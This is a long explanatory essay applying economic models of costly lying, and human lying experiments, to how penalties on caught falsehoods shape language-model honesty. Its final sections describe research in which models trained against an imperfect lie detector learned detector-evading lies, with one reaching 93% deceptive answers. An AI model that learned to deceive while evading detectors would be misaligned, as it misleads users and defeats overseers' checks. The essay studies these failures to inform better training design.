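Marginal Revolution's *Fact Checking Increases Fake News* (2022), a blog post on Min and Ederer's model, points out that voters in it can't punish politicians for lying, and that detection might do more good if they could. Suppose the trainer takes F from the model for each caught lie, in addition to the warning. In the example where the reader either uses an answer or doesn't, a lie about a bad answer earns 1 if it passes and costs F if it doesn't. The committed model becomes honest once F exceeds

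(1-p)/p.

The same fine ends all lying in the worked version of Dziuda and Salas's equilibrium. If readers couldn't see the warning, F would have to exceed 1/p in both cases. The warning lowers the necessary fine from 1.25 to 0.25 when p = 0.8, but only from 5 to 4 when p = 0.2. A warning therefore replaces little of the fine when the checker misses most lies.

Smaller fines have very different effects in the two models. With p = 0.5 and F = 0.4, the share of liars in the Dziuda and Salas example falls from 40% to 18%. In the commitment example, a fine below the threshold doesn't change the lying rate, and lying still rises as detection becomes more likely. With F = 1, the share of bad answers the AI lies about rises from about 43% when p is close to 0 to 86% when p is just under one half, then drops to zero once p exceeds one half. A trainer who gradually improved the checker might give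 up after seeing lying increase, just before further improvement would have stopped it.

Once there is a fine, this rise doesn't depend on commitment. If the model chooses freely after seeing each answer, there is an equilibrium with the same lying rate up to the same threshold. In it, the reader uses just enough of the unflagged claims that a model with a bad answer breaks even on average by lying. At p = 0.3 and F = 1, the reader uses 43% of them, so some good answers with honest labels also go unused.

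A fine makes Balbuzanov's honest equilibrium much more robust. He shows that if the sender loses an extra amount F whenever the receiver catches a lie, the receiver can respond to every warning by acting on 0. With quadratic payoffs, honesty is then an equilibrium if

p(b² + F) ≥ b².

At b = 0.1 and F = 0.01, this holds for every p from one half upwards, including the values just below 1 where warnings alone failed. The proof also works for a larger bias. At b = 1, a fine of 1 and a detection rate of one half are enough. The reader no longer needs to treat anyone caught understating as the best type.

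When the receiver decides whether to check, a larger fine F doesn't reduce lying. The receiver checks less often because each check deters more. The share of liars among senders who make each top claim must still be high enough to make checking worthwhile, and that condition doesn't depend on F. A trainer avoids this problem by fixing the checking rate in advance and keeping to it even after the model has stopped lying.

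## Imperfect standards of truth and unknown motives

The analysis so far assumes that penalties compare a label with the true support and that the reader knows how strong the model's incentive to exaggerate is. Both assumptions are optimistic, because a trainer's record of the true support contains errors and users rarely know what reward the model was trained on.

### A record with errors

Bertomeu and Cheynel study a sender whose lying cost depends on how far its report departs from an imperfect language. In the running case, the trainer's record plays the part of that language. Let t be the true support for an answer and t + x the support according to the record, so that x is the record's error. The model knows both numbers. Perhaps the record overrates any answer with many citations, and the model has picked this up in training. (An error that the model can't foresee does less harm because,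 like the checker's random misreadings, it leaves the labels unchanged.)

The model's payoff is

a - (c/2)(r - t - x)² - (e/2)(a - t)².

The reward rises with the reader's action a. The lying cost, with weight c, grows with the distance between the label and the record. The deception cost, with weight e, grows with the distance between the belief the label produces and the truth as the model knows it. A deception cost could arise in training if part of the reward depended on how well users' decisions turned out.

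Both t and x follow normal distributions, and the labels have no upper or lower limit. "Support" is therefore a score with no maximum, such as the log odds that the answer is right, and no types pool at a highest claim.

Bertomeu and Cheynel look for equilibria in which the reader's action is a straight-line function of the label. Its slope, B, measures the reader's responsiveness: how far one extra unit on the label moves the action. Raising the label slightly then gains the model B in reward. At the best label this gain equals the extra lying and deception costs:

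B = c(r - t - x) + eB(a - t).

A rational reader is right on average, so the last term averages zero. If the record's errors also average zero, average inflation is B/c. Combining the model's choice with the reader's inference gives the equation for B:

-eB² + B(eL - cD) + c = 0.

Here L is the share of the variance in the sender's own evidence that reflects the truth, and equals 1 for a perfectly informed sender. D is the variance of a label that repeats the record, divided by the variance of the truth. The equation has exactly one positive solution.

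### Two costs with opposite effects

Suppose the model is perfectly informed, and the true support and the record's error both have variance 1. Then L = 1 and D = 2. With c = 1 and no deception cost, the equation reduces to -2B + 1 = 0, so B is 0.5. The model writes the record's value plus 0.5. The reader can subtract the 0.5 but can't tell whether a high label reflects strong support or an upward error in the record, so half of the original variance in true support remains.

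When e = 1, the equation becomes B² + B - 1 = 0, and B rises to 0.62. The model passes on only 72% of the record's error and slightly exaggerates differences in true support, so the label follows the truth more closely. The remaining variance falls to 0.28, while average inflation rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

The table adds three more cases, all calculated from Bertomeu and Cheynel's equations.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Responsiveness B | Average inflation | Reader's remaining variance | Sender's average cost |
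|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 0.01 | 4.2 |

A deception cost improves the labels because the model can identify which part of the record is wrong, and repeating that part would mislead the reader. It also increases inflation, because readers respond more strongly to labels they have reason to trust, which increases the model's gain from inflating them. Readers who expect the extra inflation are not misled by it.

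A higher lying cost keeps the labels closer to the record, which reduces inflation but also reproduces more of the record's errors. Reproducing those errors is the main danger for a trainer whose reference answers are sometimes wrong. When c rises from 1 to 4 with e at 1, the average squared distance between label and record falls from 0.49 to 0.03, so falsehood almost disappears by the trainer's measure. But the reader's remaining variance rises from 0.28 to 0.44.

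Without a deception cost, c makes no difference to what the reader learns. At any c, the model passes on all of the record's error, and a heavier penalty only removes inflation that the reader was already subtracting. This applies to a language model rewarded purely for impressing its readers. If the scale has a maximum, a heavier penalty would still help because fewer claims would pool there, so a trainer would have to weigh that gain against the errors copied from the record.

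### Why the penalty can't simply be tiny

In the last row of the table, the reader recovers the true support almost exactly. Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that as c approaches zero, with any positive e held fixed, the report reveals everything the sender knows. But average inflation then grows without limit.

A weak lying cost gives the model little reason to repeat the record's errors, so the deception cost leads it to filter them out. But only the lying cost limits inflation that readers expect, and the model inflates until c times the inflation equals B. When B is close to 1, the inflation is about 1/c and the average lying cost is about 1/(2c), so both grow without limit as c approaches zero. At c = 0.01, the labels are 99 units too high on average and the model loses about 49 units of reward. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect a sender in this position to refuse to communicate if it can. A language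 model that could abstain without penalty would presumably learn to do so.

When c is exactly 0, the labels are cheap talk again, and in the only linear equilibrium readers ignore them. The outcome is still uncertain when c is small but positive, because the equation for B also has a negative solution, in which readers treat higher labels as worse news and the model labels accordingly to avoid misleading them. This equilibrium approaches an uninformative one as c shrinks, and the model may prefer it because it avoids the enormous labels.

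A very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost gives nearly full revelation at a bounded price. In the example, the sender's average cost then approaches

1/(2c) + c/2.

The first part comes from inflation, and the second from departing from the record to leave out its errors. The sum is lowest at c = 1, where it equals 1. Bertomeu and Cheynel describe this as some tolerance for lying. Free talk under the same very high deception cost would also reveal nearly everything, at a cost to the sender of only about 0.89. With the variance of the truth at 1, a lying cost leaves the sender with a lower total cost than free talk only if the standard deviation of the record's error is below about 0.89.

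A trainer could also penalize the product of the two errors, so that a false label costs more when it misleads. If this were the only penalty, the model would pass on exactly half of the record's error however heavy the penalty was. The remaining variance in the example would be 0.15, compared with 0.50 under a pure lying cost. Added to a very high deception cost in the right proportion, such a penalty brings the reader close to full information at almost no cost to the sender. (The product can be negative, which would turn the penalty into a payment. Bertomeu and Cheynel don't intend it as a literal schedule of fines.)

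### Judging deception with the same answer key

A deception cost of this kind requires someone who can eventually compare the reader's belief with the truth. Suppose the trainer instead uses a second grader to work out what a reader should have believed given the label and the record. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that the deception cost then no longer improves communication. The model's payoff depends on t and x only through their sum, so separating them does not raise its payoff. In a linear equilibrium, the labels again carry all of the record's error.

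Another grader with the same wrong reference answers therefore adds no information, however well it judges what misleads people. The trainer needs evidence with different errors, such as the outcomes of users' decisions or an expert's independent check of some answers. Even a small sample could help if the model can't tell which answers the expert will check, because the deception cost works through its average effect on the reward.

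### A private reference for each sender

Bertomeu and Cheynel hold the sender to a shared standard that contains errors, whereas Bertomeu's *Private Languages* gives each sender its own hidden reference point. For example, two analysts with the same view of a company may find different price targets easy to defend because they use different valuation models.

The mathematics is nearly the same. In Bertomeu's worked case, the sender loses (a - t - d)²/2 when the action a differs from the sender's preferred point, t + d, where d is the sender's bias. Apart from terms the sender can't affect, expanding the square gives a reward that rises with a at the rate d and a loss of (a - t)²/2, which has the form of a deception cost with e = 1. If the private reference equals the truth plus an error of variance 1, and c and d are also 1, the average inflation is again 0.62 and the remaining variance is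 again 0.28.

Kartik's quadratic example has the same structure, so his sender would also have a reason to leave out the errors in a flawed record. In Bertomeu's case, the size of the bias doesn't affect the reader's remaining variance, because the bias only shifts all the labels by a predictable amount.

The two papers differ in how costly near-full revelation is. Bertomeu finds that when types have a lowest value, the expected reporting cost stays finite as c vanishes. Each type only has to incur enough cost to separate itself from the types below it, and these costs add up from the lowest type. The normal distribution has no lowest type, and the cost is unbounded.

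A model's labels can be informative even when the private reference used to check them is unrelated to the truth. Suppose the checker compares labels with random numbers that the model knows. A model whose objective includes the reader's accuracy gains more from raising the action when support is strong, so it sets its label further above the random number. Readers can learn from the size of this departure, at least on average. In Bertomeu's normal case, however, the straight-line equilibrium is informative only if c times the variance of the random numbers exactly equals the variance of the truth. The result is therefore not a good reason for a trainer to be relaxed about a meaningless answer key.

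Bertomeu also lets senders attach a verbal category to the number without penalty, as when an analyst writes "buy" beside a price target. The sender chooses the category before seeing its private reference. When the bias is small enough, both parties do best with the category alone, next best with the category and number together, and worst with the number alone. Words can then convey nearly everything, while the reference adds noise to the number. In Bertomeu's numerical example, the combination does best at a moderate bias. A numerical penalty with a flawed answer key is thus least useful for a model whose interests are already close to its readers'.

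### When the listener doesn't know the motive

Even with a perfect record, users can subtract an exaggeration only if they know its size. Suppose some models add 0.1 to their labels and others add 0.3, and a user can't tell them apart. A label of 0.8 may then mean 0.7 or 0.5. If the two are equally likely, the user's best estimate is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.1 in either case.

Fischer and Verrecchia (2000), in *Reporting Bias*, study this problem with a manager who reports earnings to a market that doesn't know the manager's objective. In the running case, let the model gain y for each unit by which the reader's action rises, where only the model knows y. With an accurate record and no deception cost, its best label is

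r = t + yB/c.

The reader subtracts the average exaggeration, but the variation in y remains mixed with the variation in t. If t has variance 1 and y has variance v, the reader's responsiveness satisfies

B = 1/(1 + vB²/c²).

When v is zero, B is 1 and the reader learns everything, whatever the lying cost. When v is 1, the remaining variance is 0.66 at c = 0.25, 0.32 at c = 1 and 0.05 at c = 4. Here a heavier penalty helps the reader because it makes strongly and weakly tempted models behave more alike. This agrees with Fischer and Verrecchia's finding that reports become less informative as the manager's cost of biasing them falls, or as the market becomes less certain of the manager's objective.

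Unknown motives and a flawed record therefore call for opposite changes in the lying cost. Bertomeu and Cheynel combine them in an online appendix. With a perfectly informed sender, e = 1 and all three variances equal to 1, their equations give the following results:

| Lying cost c | Reader's remaining variance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 |

A weak penalty lets differences in motive dominate the labels, while a strong one fills them with the record's errors. The near-full revelation at a vanishing c also disappears. In this example the remaining variance climbs back towards 0.5. (The appendix's proof has it returning to its original value, here 1, but the equations give that only when there is no deception cost.)

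Average inflation is a poor measure of how well informed readers are. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) points out that when investors know more about managers' incentives to misreport, prices respond more to reports and the bias increases. In the example with an accurate record, c = 1 and an average y of 1, revealing each model's motive would raise average inflation from 0.68 to 1 but reduce the reader's remaining variance from 0.32 to zero. A regulator who required developers to publish their reward schemes might see labels inflate further and wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

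Senders may not want such disclosure. Fischer and Verrecchia find that a manager gains on average from being able to bias reports if the market is uncertain enough about the manager's objective. In the worked version, this happens when the variance of y exceeds the square of its mean. The sender raises the reader's belief most when it has the most to gain, and the reader can't recognize those occasions, so doesn't fully discount the reports made then.

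### Stakes and additional readers

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, generalize the problem. Each agent has a natural action, what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, which determines how costly it is to do more. In the running case, the natural action is the honest label. Their slides for a later project, *Improving Information*, list manipulation skill, private gain and willingness to cheat as possible sources of gaming ability. The agents who send high reports include both those with a high natural action and those who are good at gaming.

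Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, reports reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. The worked version of Fischer and Verrecchia's model has the same property. With c and v both at 1, true support accounts for 68% of the variation in labels and motive for the other 32%. If the reward for moving the reader quadruples, support accounts for only 34%, and the label mainly measures how much the model gains from exaggerating.

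Showing reports to more observers can therefore leave the existing observers worse informed. Suppose a public leaderboard starts ranking models partly by the support they report. If developers then train models to rank higher, they add to the incentive to inflate reported support, and users who had been interpreting the labels sensibly learn less from them.

A trainer who controls the scorer can limit this damage by making it less responsive than a rational reader would be. In the example with c and v at 1, a rational reader has a B of 0.68 and an average squared error of 0.32. If the trainer commits in advance to a B of 0.59, the error falls to 0.29, because models gain less from inflating. Without that commitment, the trainer would raise B once the labels had improved, and the inflation would return.

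### Users who meet many models

A person who uses one model for months can learn its habits. Someone who reads answers from many models, often without knowing which model wrote them, faces the same problem as the investors that Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues describe. Those investors can't remove the bias from a report when they know the manager's incentives only imprecisely. Naming the model beside each answer would help, especially if users could also see how its past labels compared with the truth. That record becomes outdated when a developer retrains the model with a different reward or penalty.

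A common penalty would also help the user correct for inflation. If each separating model inflates by about b/k, doubling k for all of them halves both their average inflation and the differences between them. A user who subtracts the average then makes smaller errors, without having to know which model is which.

Using a common record also has a drawback. Suppose a user asks four models the same question, and each model repeats its own record plus a known inflation. If the four records have independent errors of variance 1, combining the labels reduces the remaining variance from 0.50 to 0.20. If all four developers trained against the same record, every label contains the same error, and the remaining variance stays at 0.50 no matter how many models the user consults. The models' agreement would look like confirmation but would only reflect the record they share.

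## What people do when lying is costly or can be caught

The simplest way to test whether people bear a lying cost is to let them lie for money when nobody can catch them. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the result. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs and a 6 paid nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the students could keep rolling and the experimenters stayed out of the room, so nobody could tell from the die whether a student had lied.

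No reader discounts the reports here, so the payment rises with the report whether or not anyone believes it. The reward works the same way for a language model whose scorer accepts every label as true. People without a lying cost would all claim 5 francs.

Of 389 first-time participants, only 35% claimed the maximum payoff of 5 francs. Another 27% claimed 4 francs, and 6.4% claimed nothing. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi can't tell who lied, because the die rolls were private, but each payoff would turn up about one time in six if everyone were honest. Nobody gains by falsely claiming 0, so those who claimed it were presumably honest, and honest people would have rolled each of the other five results just as often. This puts the honest share at about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%. By similar reasoning, at most 22% would have claimed 5 whatever they rolled. The excess of 4s suggests that others lied but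 stopped short of the maximum.

Later studies found much the same. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top prize of $1, they took home 62 cents, whereas honest reports would have earned about 50. In almost all experiments with six equally likely results, more than a sixth of participants reported the second-highest one.

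Abeler and colleagues found almost no relation between how much people over-reported and the most they could gain by lying, which ranged from a few cents to $50. This is hard to reconcile with a lying cost that has a fixed value in money. If that cost is quadratic in the distance between the report and the die roll, tripling the payment for each step should triple the exaggeration people prefer. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payments for 80 participants and saw the same mixture of honesty, partial lies and maximal lies. They suggest that the cost of a lie may grow with the money it brings.

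The effect of experience is less clear. Among 111 people who took part in the Zurich experiment twice, the share claiming 5 francs rose from 32% to 52%. Across the 90 studies, however, people who reported repeatedly tended to claim less.

### The shape of a private cost

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi argue that a simple aversion to lying can't explain why more than one sixth of people claim 4. If the cost of lying rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie, each person has a preferred exaggeration, say two francs, and adds it to the value of their roll, up to the maximum of 5. People with a roll worth 2 then claim 4, but people with a roll worth 4 claim 5. No number below 5 gains more people than it loses, so none can be claimed by more than one sixth of people.

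Abeler and colleagues reach a different conclusion about lying costs in general. They prove that a cost with a fixed part, incurred for any lie, and a part that rises steeply with the size of the lie can reproduce the main patterns in the 90 studies, including partial lying. Suppose, for example, that a lie of d francs costs 0.25d² francs. The best lie is then two francs, for a net gain of 1 franc. Someone with a roll worth 4 has room for a lie of only one franc, for a net gain of 0.75. If every lie also carries a fixed cost of 0.9, the two-franc lie is still worthwhile but the one-franc lie isn't. People with a roll worth 4 therefore report it truthfully, while people with a roll worth 2 still lie and report 4.

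The table applies this to a group in which 39% are always honest, 10% always claim 5, and the remaining 51% have the lying cost just described. The shares are illustrative and do not come from either paper.

| Francs claimed | Observed in Zurich | Steeply rising cost only | With a fixed cost as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 15% | 15% |
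| 3 | 12.6% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 15% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 42% | 33.5% |

A fixed cost of lying could not explain the die rolls on its own either. As with the earlier flat penalty, the cost would be the same for a lie of any size, so every liar would claim 5. If a private cost explains the die rolls, it must therefore jump when a person tells any lie at all and rise further as the lie gets bigger.

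But a private cost may not be the explanation. Abeler and colleagues found eleven models that could match the same patterns, with motives as different as guilt and a dislike of inequality. Some people may also have reported a 4 for reasons unrelated to lying. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 participants choose a payoff from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die. Five took less than the maximum, and four of those five took 4 francs, perhaps because they didn't want to seem greedy.

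### Wanting to look honest

To separate these explanations, Abeler and colleagues changed conditions that shouldn't matter to someone who only dislikes telling lies. Participants privately drew a chip from an envelope and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. The share of £10 chips was 10% for 146 people and 60% for another 328, so about 131 people in each group should have drawn a £4 chip.

In the group with few £10 chips, 80 people reported £4. In the group with many, only 43 did. If nobody with a £10 chip reported £4, then 39% of the people with a £4 chip lied in the first group and 67% lied in the second. The lie was the same in both groups and gained the same £6, so a lying cost that depends only on the truth and the report, as Kartik's does, can't account for the difference.

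The difference makes sense if people care whether their report looks honest. By the same arithmetic, about 77% of £10 reports were false when £10 chips were rare, compared with 31% when they were common, so claiming £10 was much more suspicious in the first group.

In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could see the true result. People over-reported significantly less than when the draw was private, and nobody reported a result below the true one. The researchers used a double-blind procedure to ease any worry that lying would have consequences, such as exclusion from later studies. If the lying cost were purely private, people's reports would not have changed here either.

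Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, distinguish three ways a lie can be large: it can be far from the true result, earn the liar a lot of money, or claim an unlikely result. In their experiments, most liars claimed the maximum, but partial lies were more common when the experimenter couldn't see the true result. When the experimenter can see it, a partial lie doesn't hide the lying, so the liar might as well claim the maximum. Partial lying also increased when the highest result became less likely, which would have made claiming it more suspicious.

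People's expectations about the Zurich experiment help explain why so many liars there claimed 4 francs rather than 5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 people who had never taken part to guess what others had reported. On average, they expected 28% to claim 5 francs and 17% to claim 4. If everyone with a roll worth 5 claimed it, these guesses imply that 41% of the claims of 5 were false, while claims of 4 were no more common than they would be if everyone were honest. A liar could therefore avoid nearly all suspicion from such an observer by giving up one franc, and claiming 3 would bring no further benefit. But the 19 guessers with experience of the game expected 48% to claim 5 and 23% to claim 4, so they would find even claims of 4 suspicious, though less so than claims of 5.

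One result from Zurich fits this account less well. In one treatment, 137 participants took their winnings from an envelope of coins and dropped the sealed remainder into a box at the door, so nobody could link a claim to a person. They claimed about the same amounts as 140 others whose envelopes the experimenter could trace. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi conclude that people care less about the experimenter's opinion than about thinking well of themselves. It may also matter that the experimenter couldn't prove a lie in either treatment, whereas a lie is exposed when the experimenter can see the draw.

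People don't seem to lie more just because they think others do. Abeler and colleagues led two groups, 340 people in all, to believe that different shares of earlier participants had reported £10. The first group guessed 41% on average and the second guessed 62%, but 55% of the first group and 49% of the second then reported £10 themselves, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 15 percentage points or more, so people may still conform slightly.

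### When an audit can expose the lie

Tax audits can show whether people lie less when a lie is harder to hide. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately left the rest unaudited. Auditors found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported, but almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported.

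A general dislike of lying would apply to both kinds of income, so it can't easily explain this gap. Some of the gap could arise because somewhat different people earn each kind, since the self-employed have more income that only they report. The next year's returns are better evidence because extra enforcement was randomly assigned. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit both raised the income that only taxpayers reported, but had no effect on income that third parties also reported, where there was little evasion left to deter.

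These results support the idea that the probability of detection acts as a cost of lying, but they are weaker evidence that it keeps lies small. A taxpayer who hides a tenth of their fees may fear that hiding more would attract an audit, or may have received only that much in cash. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the chance of an audit changes with the amount hidden.

Detection can also change which lies people tell. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) studied a repeated game in which the uninformed party could later detect some lies, while the liar could plausibly deny others. When people had a reputation to build, they still lied, but they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. This is similar to the earlier example in which a model shifts to wordings that the checker misses.

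### Fact-checks in the laboratory

Min and Ederer's model predicts that a sender who commits to a lying rate will lie more as the checker gets better at detecting lies. Samad and Rentschler tested this with 240 students at Utah State University in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, a poster at the American Economic Association's 2024 meeting.

In each round, a ball was drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The sender's plan set how often their message would be true for each colour, and the receiver learned this plan before seeing the message. The receiver then guessed the colour and earned $2 for being right, while the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. A checker flagged false messages with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the group. Each group had 60 students, who kept the same role for 20 paid rounds but changed partners between rounds.

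With these numbers, the model predicts that senders will call a blue ball red half the time with no checker, two thirds of the time with a checker that catches 25% of lies, and always with one that catches 50%. But Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful change in lying as detection improved. Receivers behaved roughly as the theory assumes, since more of them guessed a colour when the evidence for it was stronger. The checker therefore helped them. For example, if senders called half of the blue balls red whatever the detection rate, a checker that caught half of these lies would raise the share of correct guesses from 67% to 83%. The share would stay at 67% if lying increased as the theory predicts.

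Samad and Rentschler describe the senders' behaviour as consistent with lying aversion, but the same fixed aversion in everyone would not produce a constant lying rate. If telling a lie feels as bad as losing $1, and a lie that the receiver believes earns $2, then lying is worthwhile only when the lie has more than an even chance of being believed. Such a sender would lie half the time without a checker, two thirds of the time at a detection rate of 25%, and not at all at 75%. The average could stay flat because some people stop lying as detection improves while others lie more. It could also stay flat because people choose a lying rate they are comfortable with and don't work out how the checker affects the receiver. Samad and Rentschler suggest that senders may lack the sophistication the theory requires, or may not expect receivers to reason correctly.

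### Why people stop short

People exaggerate by limited amounts even when detection is impossible, so the risk of detection can't be the basic reason they hold back. The two main possible explanations are that people are more averse to telling bigger lies and that they care how their claims look.

Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered passed all their tests, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest. They calibrated a simple version of one, in which the sender bears a fixed cost for any lie and a further cost proportional to the probability that a report like theirs is false. This version reproduced the patterns in the 90 studies and in the new experiments, even though its costs don't depend on how far the report is from the truth. The fixed cost keeps many people from lying at all, and the fear of suspicion leads some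 of those who do lie to claim less than the maximum.

Concern for reputation might be enough to explain people's reports without a private cost of lying, depending on what people think others suspect. Abeler and colleagues reject a model in which people care only about the probability that others think they lied, because it often predicts that everyone will make the same report. A 2016 theoretical paper by Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, also called *Lies in Disguise*, instead assumes that people dislike being thought to have cheated by a large amount. One equilibrium of their model includes honest people, partial liars and maximal liars.

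On present evidence, reputation explains partial lying better than a cost that depends only on distance from the truth. Kartik's model can still be a useful approximation. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi point out that its general form fits their results if the last step, from 4 to 5, is especially costly, and they interpret such a cost as shorthand for not wanting to look like a liar. But a k estimated in one setting may not carry over to another, because the cost changes with how common good results are and who can see the truth. The human evidence therefore can't show how a language model will respond to a graded penalty, which grows with distance whether or not anyone suspects a lie.

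## What penalties on caught falsehoods do in language-model training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models in a setting close to the audit model. Their training labels usually favoured a lie if a detector missed it and the truth if the detector caught it. They varied the detection rate and counted how many of the trained models' answers were deceptive.

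The dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a finance chief asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened, and the background facts include a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer describes the glitch and the deceptive one denies it. Because the facts are in the prompt, the language model has the information it needs to answer truthfully, as does the sender in Kartik's model.

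The detector is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and then used it only to label most of the others. The labels simulate two kinds of rater. An expert who recognises lies judges the answers the detector flags, and a cheaper rater, who prefers undetected lies to the truth, judges the rest. An uncaught lie therefore earns a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie -1.

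The model never receives these rewards directly. They set the probability that a label favours one answer over the other, which for a lie with reward R is

e^R / (e^R + e^1).

An uncaught lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time, and a caught lie 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for the caught lie, but its formula gives 12%.) Cundy and Gleave used the labels to train a reward model, which then scored the language model's own answers in GRPO. In a separate method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the language model learned from the stored pairs without writing any answers.

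### Break-even detection and the results

Suppose the detector caught lies at random with probability p. A lie would then earn 2 - 3p on average and the truth would earn 1, so honesty would pay once p exceeded 1/3. In the earlier notation, a lie brings a bonus of 1 and getting caught costs F = 3, so the penalty deters lying when pF is above 1. The break-even rate is slightly higher on the labels. They favour the lie in a share 0.73 - 0.61p of pairs, which falls below one half at a p of about 0.38. (Both thresholds follow from the paper's rewards but do not appear in it.)

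With GRPO, honesty required a detection rate far above 38%. More than 85% of answers were deceptive once detection fell below roughly 70 to 75%. In an appendix, the change comes nearer 60%, so the exact point is uncertain. With DPO, deception rose only gradually as detection got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. The third column comes from the formula for the labels.

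| Training method | Detection rate | Labels favouring the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

The last model lied in nearly every answer, even though the labels favoured the truthful answer in 62% of pairs. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave deceptive answers 22% of the time before this training.

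### Why detection was not a random audit

The detector gave each answer a score that depended partly on wording, so it did not catch lies at random. Its 57% detection rate was an average over lies it reliably caught and lies it reliably missed, and a lie it reliably missed received a reward of 2 every time.

GRPO can find such lies because it reinforces the model's own highest-scoring answers. After training at 57% detection, almost all of the model's answers scored below the threshold for being flagged. The detector therefore caught almost none of the lies the model actually told, and the model's lying cost was close to zero, much as in the earlier example with two wordings.

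DPO trains the model on only one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this makes it hard for the model to learn how lies that escape detection differ from lies that are caught. The model still learns how often the labels favor lies, which would explain why its lying rises slowly as the detector catches fewer lies.

But if some lies always pass, a model that could always find one would do best to lie at any detection rate below 100%. GRPO sometimes produced an honest model anyway, seemingly because the reward model learns about uncaught lies only from the examples in its training data. Of the 58,500 pairs used for preference learning, about 25,000 contain an uncaught lie at a detection rate of 57%, and about 2,900 do at 95%. With so few examples at the higher rate, the reward model may not learn to score uncaught lies above the truth.

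Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model on the true rewards, which let it learn the detector's misses from fewer examples. Deception was generally higher with this model at the same detection rate. About 90% of answers were deceptive when the detector caught 70% of lies, compared with 25% when it caught 88%. Honesty at high detection rates therefore depended partly on the reward model having learned little about the detector's misses. A better reward model can remove that safeguard, so it is weaker than a penalty that makes lying reduce the expected reward.

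A trainer could avoid the problem by sending answers to the expert at random. Cundy and Gleave calculate what this would achieve with the number of expert labels that their method uses, including those needed to train the detector. The rewards in the table are recalculated from their formula. (They print -0.29, 0.24 and 1.475, but the comparison with the truth's reward of 1 comes out the same way.)

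| Share of answers that are lies | Detector | Share of answers the expert could check at random | Average reward for a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 45.5% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 33.9% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 80% detection, 5% false alarms, cheaper to train | 15% | 1.55 |

Random checks would deter lying in the first case and fail in the last. In the middle case, they are just enough on the raw rewards but fall short of the 38% required on the labels. A detector therefore makes much better use of the expert's time when lies are rare. But its detection rate can collapse during training, while a random check's rate stays the same whatever the model writes. Cundy and Gleave did not train any models with random checks, so this comparison is theoretical.

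### Staying close to an honest model

GRPO usually includes a second penalty, for moving away from a reference model. It equals a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The reference model in this experiment was a fine-tuned version of Llama that rarely lied.

At a detection rate of about 70%, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were uncaught lies, although the answers became increasingly repetitive. At a detection rate of about 90%, β made much less difference, and it had no clear effect on DPO.

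A standard result about this kind of training helps to explain the pattern. If a lie earns g more than the truth, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of lying by

e^(g/β).

If the reference model lies 5% of the time and g is 1, the best policy lies 13% of the time at β = 1, 28% at β = 0.5, 74% at β = 0.25 and almost always at β = 0.1. A fairly small change in β can therefore make a mostly honest model mostly dishonest. These values of β can't be matched to those in the experiment, because the learned reward has its own scale.

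The KL penalty resembles a lying cost, since a lie has to bring enough reward to offset it. But its size depends on how unlikely the answer would have been under the reference model, not on how far the answer is from the truth. A large lie that the reference model often told would be penalized less than a small one that it never told. If the reference model is dishonest, the penalty discourages the trained model from becoming more honest.

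### Larger models

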